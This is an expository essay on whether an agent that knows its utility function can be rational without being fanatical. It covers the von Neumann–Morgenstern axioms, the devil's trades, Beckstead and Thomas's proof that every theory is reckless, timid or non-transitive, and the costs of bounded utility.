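# Can an agent know its utility function completely, be rational, and not be fanatical?

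## What is a fully specified utility function, and what counts as fanatical?

Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The agent's utility function assigns a number, or utility, to every outcome. For each option, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the highest sum. Blaise Pascal worked out an early form of this rule in 1654, using money rather than utility, to settle how gamblers should divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, arguing that extra money brings less satisfaction the more one already has. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the modern foundation in 1944, as Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*.

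The theory permits fanatical agents. An agent that assigns a number to every outcome and always acts on those numbers might stake all it has on a tiny chance of an enormously good outcome, give up every other good for one cause, or listen to nobody. David Hume held that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason, and Buchak notes that people often call decision theory "Humean" because it too judges an agent's means but not its ends. This does not mean that the theory requires agents to be fanatical. A single example of a coherent agent that knows its utility function and is not fanatical would be enough to show that it doesn't.

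### Outcomes, prospects and expected utility

An outcome is a description of the world detailed enough to include everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, which lists what might happen and the chance of each possibility. Both definitions come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book defending expected utility theory.

Outcomes have to be described in detail because preferences depend on the details. Few people have a fixed preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer". As Hausman points out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, it depends on the hour, the weather and the meal. Beer with breakfast cereal and beer after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon are different outcomes, and they can have very different utilities. The description also has to include moral considerations. If Bonnie would enjoy an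 evening out but has promised to babysit, she has to rate the outcome "out with friends, promise broken", and she may well rate it below staying in.

The expected utility of a prospect X is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over all outcomes o, where p(o) is the probability of o under X and u(o) is its utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker most prefers to be dry with free hands, then to be dry and carrying an umbrella, then to be wet. The probability of rain is 0.6. The table gives two utility functions for this walker.

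| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function: take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First function: leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second function: take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second function: leave umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Both functions rank the outcomes the same way, yet the walker should take the umbrella under the first and leave it under the second. So a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine what to do under uncertainty. The relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes also matter, and a theory that uses them must explain where they come from.

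### The four axioms

It is unclear whether people can determine their exact utilities by introspection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started instead from an agent's preferences between prospects, which are easier to identify, and set out four conditions on those preferences.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good. It never draws a blank.

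*Transitivity* requires that if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C. The usual defence is that an agent who violates it can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each swap, so after three swaps she has her original offer again and is $60 poorer.

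*Continuity* applies when an agent prefers the best of three prospects to the middle one and the middle one to the worst. It requires that there be some probability p at which the agent finds the middle prospect exactly as good as a lottery that yields the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. Hausman gives the example of Arlo, who prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to slow fatal torture. Continuity implies that Arlo should accept some chance of torture, perhaps extremely small, to get $100 instead of $10. Hausman asks whether Arlo would be irrational to refuse, and leaves the question open. A defender of the axiom can reply that people who drive across town to save a few dollars already run a slight risk of a dreadful death.

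*Independence* requires the agent to ignore whatever two prospects have in common. Suppose two lotteries depend on the same coin flip. Both pay the same prize on tails, but on heads the first pays something the agent likes better. The agent should then prefer the first lottery, whatever the tails prize is. Critics of the theory have attacked this condition more than the other three, but Hausman finds it easier to defend at first glance than its reputation suggests, because an agent who picks the first lottery can do no worse and may do better.

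Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, then there is a utility function u such that the agent finds prospect X at least as good as prospect Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. Conversely, anyone who ranks prospects by expected utility meets the four conditions. The theorem covers prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and Gustafsson needs a further condition to extend it to prospects with an infinite list of outcomes.

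The proof establishes only an equivalence, and mathematics can't settle whether rationality demands the axioms. Gustafsson thinks money-pump arguments, of the kind the dean illustrates, show that violating completeness, transitivity or independence is irrational. For continuity he finds only "almost a money-pump argument". This gap matters because continuity is the axiom that keeps any one good or evil from counting infinitely more than another.

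### Building a utility function from choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows the method with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1. To place Bangkok, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the odds until she does not mind which she gets. If this happens when the lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

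That one answer determines every other choice between gambles over the three cities. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should choose Bangkok instead. A 90% chance of Cardiff and a 10% chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.9, so she should choose it over Bangkok.

The general proof follows the same lines. *Preferences and Utility*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, sets it out for a finite stock of outcomes. Take the best outcome and the worst. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the outcome's utility. Now take any complicated prospect. Independence allows the agent to replace each outcome in it with the matching lottery between best and worst. Multiply out the probabilities, and the whole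 prospect collapses into one lottery between best and worst. The chance of the best outcome in this lottery is the prospect's expected utility, and since the agent likes a greater chance of the best outcome better than a smaller one, it prefers whichever prospect has the higher figure. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also covers cases without a best or worst outcome, but the construction then takes more steps.)

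The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up, and the traveller would make the same choices. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant gives a function that represents the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. So there is no fact about how much utility an outcome has in itself, and no way to compare two people's utilities without further assumptions. Two travellers with identical numbers may feel very differently, with one thrilled to visit Cardiff and the other seeing it only as the least bad option. The size of the numbers therefore doesn't show whether an agent is fanatical, since multiplying every utility by a million would not make the agent any more zealous.

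### A summary of preferences or a measure of value

So far, utility has been a summary of what the agent prefers, as Hausman insists it should be. On his account, an agent that "maximises utility" does what it most prefers among the things it believes it can do, and utility is not another good that people seek alongside health or friendship.

A summary of this kind already contains the agent's attitude to risk. The textbook's example is a cautious person choosing among sums of money, with $0 at utility 0 and $1,000,000 at utility 1. She would rather have $300,000 for certain than an even chance of a million or nothing, although the gamble pays half a million on average. Half a million dollars has a utility of about 0.73 for her, because she would give it up for the gamble only if the chance of winning the million were at least 73 per cent. She would even pay $1,000 to be rid of a 0.03 per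 cent chance of losing everything. This may be because the second half-million would do less for her life than the first, or because she hates taking chances. The figure of 0.73 is the same either way, so we can't tell from the function which explanation is right.

Many philosophers, however, think that some outcomes are better than others by a definite amount, regardless of what anyone would choose under risk. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, compare saving ten lives for certain with an even chance of saving nine or eleven. If every life counts the same, the two prospects have equal expected value. An agent that still prefers to save ten for certain is averse to risk in a way that the value of the outcomes doesn't explain. Expected utility theory allows this preference, because the utility of saving ten lives can be set above the midpoint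 between the utilities of saving nine and eleven. Expected value theory is stricter and ranks prospects by their expected value, so the agent must be indifferent. Beckstead and Thomas usefully keep the words "utility" and "value" apart for this reason.

The founders of expected utility theory disagreed about how closely von Neumann and Morgenstern's function is related to the older idea of utility in riskless situations. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases without known probabilities, warned against confusing the two. Kenneth Arrow called a numerical measure of utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". John Broome offers a way to connect them. As Beckstead and Thomas describe his position, the question of how much better one outcome is than another is at best ambiguous, but the ranking of gambles can give it a definite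 meaning.

How we interpret an agent's utility function determines where fanaticism could come from. Suppose an agent prefers a hundred more years of happy life for certain to a one-in-a-trillion chance of a quadrillion such years, with immediate death otherwise. If its utility function summarises its preferences, a quadrillion years must have less than a trillion times the utility of a hundred, so the gamble has lower expected utility. Maximising expected utility cannot lead the agent to take a gamble it does not already prefer, because its preferences determine the utilities. If the agent did take this gamble, the fanaticism would come from its preferences rather than from the calculation.

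Now suppose instead that value is independent of the agent's preferences, that each happy year is as good as any other, and that a rational agent must maximise expected value. The gamble then has an expected value of a thousand happy years, and the alternative has a hundred. A rational agent must take the gamble, however strongly it recoils. The utility function now determines what the agent must choose, but only because we added two substantive claims, one about how good long lives are and one about how to handle risk. Someone who finds the result absurd can reject either claim and keep the four axioms.

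The summary reading does not fully answer the worry. The traveller's one answer about Bangkok settled many other choices, some of which she may never have thought about. In the same way, the axioms can tie an agent's ordinary preferences to strange ones, so an agent that has never considered a one-in-a-trillion gamble may discover that only one answer is consistent with its other preferences. But consistency does not determine which preference the agent must revise. Buchak distinguishes a narrow instruction, "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation", from a wide one, which asks only that there be some utility function whose expectation the agent maximises. The axioms express the wide instruction, which an agent that dislikes what its preferences imply can satisfy by revising them.

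### What "fully specified" adds

A fully specified utility function is complete, known to the agent with certainty, and unchanging. The four axioms guarantee only the first of these properties.

A complete utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so it either ranks one of any two outcomes higher or counts them as equal. This is a strong condition. The *Decision Theory* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires ranking such outcomes.

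An agent can satisfy the axioms while its utility function is, in Buchak's word, "opaque" to it, much as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. Buchak considers it one of the theorem's attractions that an agent can comply without looking inward for numbers. What a self-knowing agent would know again depends on how we interpret utility. If the function summarises preferences, the agent knows which prospects it prefers. If the function measures value, the agent knows how good everything is, which requires knowing ethics as well as itself. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility dispute that satisfying the axioms is enough for having a utility function, because the same preferences also fit a description on which the agent has different beliefs and does not maximise expected utility. Anyone who accepts this argument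 would want to know what the agent's self-knowledge is about, beyond its preferences.

The third property is that the function stays the same over time. Economists usually take preferences as "given", meaning known and fixed before the agent chooses, but Hausman treats this as a way of making the theory usable. He sees nothing irrational in a change of preferences, though rationality may call for some stability. A fixed utility function also does not imply fixed behaviour, because an agent that is certain of everything it values can still have much to learn about the world. In one of Hausman's examples, Margaret prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee ice cream until she reads about an outbreak of *E. coli* from strawberry ice cream. She may then choose coffee because the probabilities of a pleasant dessert and a week of illness have changed, while her utilities for them can stay the same.

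### Three meanings of "fanatical"

In decision theory, "fanaticism" most often refers to gambling on long odds. Beckstead and Thomas call an agent *reckless* if, for any finite good, however large, and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite payoff big enough that the agent would give up the certain good for that probability of getting it. They note that others call nearly the same thing "fanaticism", but they avoid that word because writers have attached it to several distinct conditions. A reckless pensioner would sign away her house and pension for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning, or any smaller chance, if the jackpot were large enough. Buying an ordinary ticket with spare change is not reckless in this sense, and neither is having a dangerous operation with decent odds. Under expected utility theory, an agent is reckless about a good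 exactly when its utility for that good has no upper limit. An agent with the opposite fault, *timidity*, will at some point refuse even a slight fall in the probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff would become.

Outside decision theory, "fanatic" more often means someone devoted to one cause. *Single-mindedness* means giving all one's resources to one goal at the expense of everything else one could value. A chess player who neglects his job, marriage and health for the sake of his rating is single-minded. He may still be cautious, playing for draws and never risking his rating on a long shot.

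"Fanatical" also describes people who cannot be persuaded to change course. *Refusal of correction* means treating no advice, objection or instruction as a reason to change one's goal or to stop pursuing it. For example, a man building a garden wall might carry on after a surveyor has told him that it will fall, his neighbours have objected and the council has ordered him to stop. He may have plenty of other interests and no taste for gambling, while the chess player may do everything his coach says.

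A person can have one of these traits without the others, so an argument that a rational agent must have one does not show that it must have the others. Recklessness depends on how utility grows as payoffs become enormous, and single-mindedness depends on which goods raise utility and how they trade off against each other. Refusal of correction depends mainly on whether the agent knows its utility function and whether that function is permanent, which the axioms do not address. The answer may therefore be different for each meaning of "fanatical".

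## When does maximising expected utility favour a tiny chance over a sure good?

If an agent maximises expected utility and its utility function has no upper limit, it will give up any sure good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. If the function has a limit, there are some sure goods the agent will not give up for a tiny chance of anything. Both kinds of function satisfy the four axioms, so the axioms do not determine whether an agent favours the tiny chance. The argument that everyone has a problem here, whatever their utilities, begins with a story about the devil.

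### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. The person accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998, and the person accepts again. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so after n trades the ticket gives 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years of happy life that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

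Each trade looked good on its own, because refusing it would mean giving up ten times as much life to avoid an extra risk of death of at most one in a thousand. But someone who accepts every trade gives up a certain year of life for almost certain death.

The person could have stopped after the tenth trade, which in the retelling in *Tiny probabilities of great value* would have left them with ten billion years at a probability above 0.99. But the eleventh trade offers a hundred billion years at a probability only 0.1 per cent lower, and it is hard to say why that trade is bad if the tenth was good. Philosophers call arguments of this form spectrum arguments. Most involve trading the length of a life against its quality, and a critic can reply that nobody knows how to measure quality. Beckstead and Thomas point out that probability, by contrast, has a well-understood scale, with no natural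 boundary between "high" and "low" at which to stop.

Smaller cuts in probability lead to the same result after more trades. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* starts with saving one life for certain, then moves to saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999. Each further trade offers more lives and cuts the probability by the same proportion. Bringing the chance below one in 10^21 takes about 48,000 trades at the devil's rate and about 48 million at Wilkinson's.

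### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

In the general argument, a payoff is a finite amount of some good, such as years of life or lives saved, measured from a fixed baseline. "Payoff x with probability p" means a chance p of getting x and otherwise staying at the baseline.

*Recklessness* is the claim that, whatever the sure payoff x and however small the probability p above zero, some payoff y is large enough to make a chance p of y better than a guaranteed x.

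*Timidity* is the claim that, by any standard of closeness, there are a payoff x and two close probabilities p and q, with p > q > 0, such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting y with probability q, no matter how good y is.

A standard of closeness is a rule for when one probability counts as only slightly lower than another. For example, one standard counts any reduction of up to 0.1 per cent as slight. People may disagree about what is slight, so a theory is timid only if, under every standard, however strict, there is a slight reduction in probability that no increase in the payoff can make up for.

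Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. They prove this by assuming that a theory is transitive and not timid, then showing that it must be reckless.

1. Since the theory is not timid, there is some standard of closeness by which a larger payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability. That is, for any payoff x and any close probabilities p > q, there is a payoff y such that y with probability q is better than x with probability p.
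2. Take any sure payoff x and any target probability r, however tiny. Go down from probability 1 to r in a finite number of slight falls.
3. At each fall, raise the payoff enough to make the new prospect better than the one before. Step 1 guarantees that a large enough payoff exists.
4. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first. So there is a payoff that, with probability r, is better than x for sure.
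5. Since x and r could have been any payoff and any probability, the theory is reckless.

Someone might doubt step 2. Perhaps the slight falls get slighter and slighter, so that the probability goes from 0.6 to 0.55 to 0.525 and creeps towards one half without ever getting past it. To exclude this, Beckstead and Thomas require that the numbers close to any given probability include all those in some interval around it, however narrow. Once the sequence has entered the interval around one half, a single slight fall takes it to exactly one half, and another takes it below. The same holds at every other place where the sequence might stall. (In mathematical terms, the range from r to 1 is compact, so a finite number of such intervals covers it.)

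The proof does not assume that agents maximise expected utility, so it also applies to other decision rules, including those on which agents ignore small probabilities. It does not show which of the three properties to accept. Larry Temkin and some other philosophers deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to agree, though they grant that their results could be read as support for that view. Wilkinson, who defends recklessness under the name "fanaticism", concedes that an opponent may prefer to deny that a larger payoff can always make up for a slightly lower probability. He sees no obvious problem with this denial except that it is counterintuitive, and he considers his other arguments for fanaticism stronger. The devil's trades therefore challenge the view that recklessness is absurd but do not refute it.

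### Why the upper limit decides

An agent that maximises expected utility must have transitive preferences, because it ranks every prospect by a single number. It must therefore be reckless or timid. To find out which, we can set the utility of the baseline at 0, since the zero point is arbitrary. The expected utility of payoff x with probability p is then p × u(x), because the other possible outcome is the baseline, which adds 0.

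Suppose first that utility has no upper limit. For any sure payoff x and any probability p above zero, the agent prefers y with probability p to x for sure if p × u(y) is greater than u(x), that is, if u(y) is greater than u(x)/p. Since u(x)/p is finite, however large, some payoff y has a utility greater than it, and so the agent is reckless.

Now suppose utility has an upper limit, M. Take any payoff x with a utility above zero, and choose a probability p smaller than u(x)/M. For every payoff y, p × u(y) is at most p × M, which is less than u(x). No prize at that probability is worth giving up x for, so the agent is not reckless.

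Together, these two arguments show that an agent that maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper bound. Beckstead and Thomas prove the first half for expected value, say the proof of the converse is similar, and note that the same reasoning works for expected utility.

They also show that such an agent is timid exactly when its utility has an upper bound. Let M be the lowest number that utility never exceeds, and let p > q be two probabilities, however close. Since q/p is less than 1, some payoff x has a utility of at least (q/p) × M. Then p × u(x) is at least q × M, and no payoff with probability q can do better. If utility has no upper bound, some payoff always makes up for the fall from p to q. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has exactly one of the two faults.

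Both results concern one kind of good at a time. An agent's utility might level off as its own life gets longer but rise without limit as it saves more lives. Such an agent would refuse to risk a long life for a tiny chance of an even longer one, but would give up the certainty of saving many people for a tiny chance of saving vastly more.

### Two agents meet the devil

The simplest unbounded utility function for years of happy life is u(x) = x, where every year adds the same utility. A simple bounded one is u(x) = x/(x+100), which gives a hundred years a utility of 100/200, or 0.5, and a thousand years 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. More years are always better, but utility never reaches 1. The table gives the expected utility of the devil's tickets under both functions.

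| Trades accepted | Years | Probability | Expected utility, u(x) = x | Expected utility, u(x) = x/(x+100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9990 | 9.99 | 0.0908 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9980 | 99.8 | 0.4990 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 997 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 9,960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 99,501 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 994,015 | 0.9939 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 0.9930 | 9,930,210 | 0.9930 |
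| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10^−22 | 1.9 × 10^49,978 | 1.9 × 10^−22 |

Under u(x) = x, each trade multiplies expected utility by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99, so the agent has as much reason to make the last trade as the first, and it accepts all 50,000. It judges the odds correctly and expects to die that night, but it still considers the final ticket by far the best.

Under u(x) = x/(x+100), the agent stops after the fifth trade. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 years adds about 0.0089 to the utility of the prize, while cutting the probability by 0.1 per cent lowers expected utility by about 0.001, so the agent makes the fifth trade. Going from 100,000 to a million years adds only 0.0009, slightly less than the loss from the lower probability, so it refuses the sixth. In general, the agent accepts the devil's trade whenever its current ticket is for fewer than 89,900 years.

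The agent would still prefer the fifth ticket to the sixth if the devil offered more than a million years on the sixth. At the sixth ticket's probability, no prize could give an expected utility above 0.994015, because every prize has a utility below 1. The fifth ticket's expected utility is 0.994016. So this agent is timid, as the proof requires. The fifth ticket is also the best of all 50,001, and the agent would choose it if the devil offered them all at once.

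An agent that is timid in this way will still take some long-shot gambles. It will not give up x sure years for a gamble whose chance of success is x/(x+100) or less. This threshold is 50 per cent for a hundred sure years and slightly under 1 per cent for one. The agent would give up one sure year for a 1 per cent chance of, say, 20,000 years and a 99 per cent chance of immediate death, but not for a 0.9 per cent chance of any number of years.

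### Diminishing returns are not enough

An agent can be reckless even if each extra year adds less utility than the one before. Beckstead (2013), in his doctoral thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, gives the example of a utility function equal to the square root of the number of years. Its slope approaches zero as the years increase, but it has no upper limit. Multiplying the years by 10 multiplies the utility by about 3.16, which easily makes up for a 0.1 per cent fall in probability. An agent with this function is averse to risk, but too weakly to turn down any of the devil's trades.

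Whether an agent is reckless can also differ from how it responds to the devil's particular offers, as the following functions show.

| Utility of x years | Upper limit | Reckless? | Trades accepted, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | none | yes | 50,000 |
| √x | none | yes | 50,000 |
| log₁₀(1 + x) | none | yes | 999 |
| x/(x + 100) | 1 | no | 5 |
| x/(x + 10^50,000) | 1 | no | 50,000 |

With the logarithm, each trade adds about 1 to the utility of the prize. After 999 trades that utility is about 999, and adding 1 more no longer makes up for losing 0.1 per cent of the probability. The agent stops there, with a 37 per cent chance of 10^999 years. But it is still reckless, because a more generous devil could keep it trading forever by squaring the number of years at each trade after the first. The utility of the prize would then roughly double every time.

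The last function in the table has an upper limit, but it reaches only half that limit at 10^50,000 years. For shorter lives it is almost a straight line, so the agent behaves much like one with u(x) = x and accepts every trade on the list. It would stop at the 50,003rd trade. By definition the agent is not reckless, but an observer at the deathbed could not tell this from its choices. A bound guarantees that the agent will at some point refuse to trade probability for payoff, but that point depends on how soon utility levels off.

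### What knowing the function adds

Suppose each of these agents knows its utility function completely. Each can then work out in advance how many trades it will make. The agent with u(x) = x will make all of them, and the agent with u(x) = x/(x+100) will make five. Knowing this doesn't change when either agent stops. Whether an agent is reckless depends on the shape of its utility function, so complete knowledge of that function does not imply recklessness.

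An argument that a rational, self-knowing agent must be reckless therefore needs a further premise, that the agent's utility has no upper bound. That premise might come from ethics. Beckstead and Thomas note that, on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving a million lives is a million times as good as improving one life by the same amount, however many lives have already gone well. Caring more about the badly off, or about equality as well as welfare, does not automatically impose a limit. If value is unbounded and a rational agent must maximise expected value, then a rational agent must be reckless.

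These are the two claims behind the gamble on a quadrillion happy years, and Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also treats rejecting either one as a way to avoid fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas think that combining unbounded value with bounded utility requires implausibly extreme risk aversion, and every bound has further problems. Unbounded utility has its own problems, including the St Petersburg gamble, whose expected utility is infinite, and Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising an astronomical reward.

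Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a wide range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

### Very bad outcomes

The same reasoning applies to losses. Russell gives the example of Kayla, who has a cough that is probably an allergy but might be COVID-19. She misses her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there. She gives up something of value to avoid a small chance of something much worse, and few people would call her a fanatic. A negatively reckless agent, however, will accept any sure loss, however terrible, to avoid an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one. An agent that maximises expected utility is negatively reckless exactly when its utility has no lower bound, by the same proof with the signs reversed.

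A utility function can be bounded above without being bounded below. Suppose an agent's utility is x/(x+100) for x years of happiness and −x for x years of suffering. The agent stops after five of the devil's trades, but it would choose a hundred years of suffering for certain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of any period of suffering longer than a hundred trillion years. To avoid recklessness about both gains and losses, an agent needs a utility function that is bounded both above and below.

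Beckstead and Thomas find the lower limit harder to believe, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become any less bad. A lower limit also makes an agent seek risks when it faces terrible outcomes. If x years of suffering have a utility of −x/(x+100), the agent prefers a 99.4 per cent chance of a million years of suffering to a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years.

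## What must an agent with bounded utility accept?

An agent whose utility has an upper limit is timid rather than reckless, and several philosophers think timidity is the worse fault. Most of their objections rest on the fact that the closer an agent is to its limit, the less any further good can add to its utility. This makes the agent extremely unwilling to risk what it has, and makes its choices depend on how much good already exists.

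### Extreme caution near the limit

If the earlier agent with u(x) = x/(x+100) is sure of 10,000 units of some good, its utility is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.9901. It would turn down a 99 per cent chance of any prize, however large, because the gamble's expected utility is below 0.99. If the units are lives, it would rather save 10,000 people for certain than have a 99 per cent chance of saving a billion.

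Beckstead and Thomas use a coin toss to make this caution look stranger. The first option gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years already bring an agent's utility close enough to its upper limit, the extra years add less than the extra second takes away, and the agent chooses the first option. How many years are enough depends on the function. With u(x) = x/(x+100), a trillion is enough if a second of misery lowers utility about as much as a first second of happiness raises it. The extra second then lowers utility by about 3 × 10^−10, and no number of years beyond a trillion can add more than 10^−10.

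Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a moral version of the example. One option brings many happy lives if a coin lands heads and one headache if it lands tails. The other brings far more happy lives on heads but two headaches on tails. An agent whose utility is near its upper limit may choose the first option to avoid the extra headache. If its utility also has a lower limit, it may accept far more unhappy lives on heads so that two people rather than one get a lollipop on tails.

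Beckstead and Thomas have a case designed to block one defence of the agent, that a slight fall in the probability of an enormous payoff is itself a serious loss. A raffle has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to redesign the mechanism so that it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it will malfunction and save only 999. The next redesign saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions, and so on. Each change multiplies the likely benefit by ten, and with a probability of one in a thousand it saves at most one fewer person. The agent with u(x) = x/(x+100) accepts six of these changes and refuses the seventh. By then the mechanism saves a billion people if it works and 994 if it malfunctions, and the agent would refuse to lower the 994 to 993 however much the billion increased.

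A defender of bounded utility can choose a function that levels off later, such as x/(x+K) with K far above 100, so that the agent will still take risks for more when the stakes are large. But a larger K also makes the agent accept long shots when the stakes are ordinary. If K is a trillion, an agent sure of 10,000 units will stake them on any chance better than about one in a hundred million, if the prize is large enough.

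Changing the size of the stakes can also reverse an agent's preference between gambles with the same structure. Suppose the agent with K = 100 can have one unit for certain or a 90 per cent chance of two. The expected utilities are 0.0099 and 0.0176, so it gambles. If both prizes are a thousand times larger, they are 0.909 and 0.857, so it takes the sure thing. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that a ranking of prospects by moral value should not change when every value in them grows by the same factor. A theory can keep this principle without being reckless, but Wilkinson shows that it must then treat some imperceptibly small differences in probability as enormously important. Agents with bounded utility avoid that result by giving up the principle.

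### Goods that exist elsewhere

So far the agent has started with none of the good it cares about. Suppose instead that some of that good already exists somewhere the agent cannot affect, and that its utility depends on the total. It can add 10 units for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of adding 10,000.

| Units that exist elsewhere | Utility added by 10 sure units | Expected utility added by a 1% chance of 10,000 | Choice |
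|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0909 | 0.0099 | sure thing |
| 1,000 | 0.000819 | 0.000819 | indifferent |
| 10,000 | 0.0000098 | 0.0000493 | gamble |

In the last row, the sure option raises the total from 10,000 to 10,010 and utility from 0.990099 to 0.990109. The gamble has a 1 per cent chance of raising the total to 20,000 and utility to 0.995025. Winning the gamble would add about 0.0049 to utility, so the expected gain is 0.000049, which is five times what the sure option adds.

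The table follows from a simple rule. If b units exist elsewhere, then x more units add [100/(b+100)] × [x/(x+b+100)] to the agent's utility. The first factor is the same for every option, so the agent ranks its options as if nothing existed elsewhere and its utility function were x/(x+b+100). Distant goods therefore have the same effect as a larger K. They make the agent more willing to take risks, so the bound gives this kind of agent less protection against long shots. If it believes that the universe already contains a trillion units, it will give up ten sure units for any chance better than about one in a hundred billion, provided the prize is big enough.

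Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory depends on distant facts in some way. The following version of their argument uses numbers that fit the agent above. A distant galaxy, which nobody here can influence, will contain 10,000 happy lives with probability 0.9, and otherwise none. The agent can start one of two programmes for creating happy lives nearby.

| | Probability 0.9 | Probability 0.009 | Probability 0.091 |
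|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Added by the first programme | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Added by the second programme | a trillion | 0 | 0 |

The second programme offers a hundred million times as many lives with a hundred times the probability. With the first, however, the universe has a 0.909 chance of containing 10,000 lives, so the expected utility is 0.909 × 0.990099, or 0.9. With the second, it has a 0.9 chance of containing a trillion and ten thousand lives, so the expected utility is slightly less than 0.9. The agent chooses the first programme, and would do so however many lives the second created. Beckstead and Thomas use a more extreme example, in which the better programme offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability.

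The reason for this choice is that the second programme succeeds only when the universe already contains many happy lives. For some goods, that would be a sensible reason to reject it. For example, a relief agency should not send grain only in years of good harvest. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the same is true of happy lives. They argue that greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would not be trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

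The same mechanism can make a timid agent gamble. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a past as happy as the present, but cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true, while another would benefit a few people only if the records are false. Suppose the world contains a million units of good if the records are true and 100 if they are false, and the chance of falsification is one in ten thousand. An agent with u(x) = x/(x+100) then prefers adding 10 units in the unlikely case to adding 1,000 in the almost certain one, because the gain in expected utility is about 24 times larger. Tarsney has shown more generally that agents with bounded utility can also favour long shots when they are uncertain enough about the background value.

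### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

This dependence on distant facts resembles an older problem in population ethics. On one view, an outcome is better when the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. Whether it is good to have a child then depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their welfare affects whether the child would raise or lower the average. Wilkinson raises a version of this "Egyptology Objection" against those who reject recklessness.

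He starts from what he calls *Background Independence*, the principle that adding the same known outcome to two prospects never changes which is better. The agent violates this principle because it takes ten sure units when nothing exists elsewhere but gambles when 10,000 units do. To choose well, it needs to know how much good ancient Egypt contained, even though its choice can't affect that.

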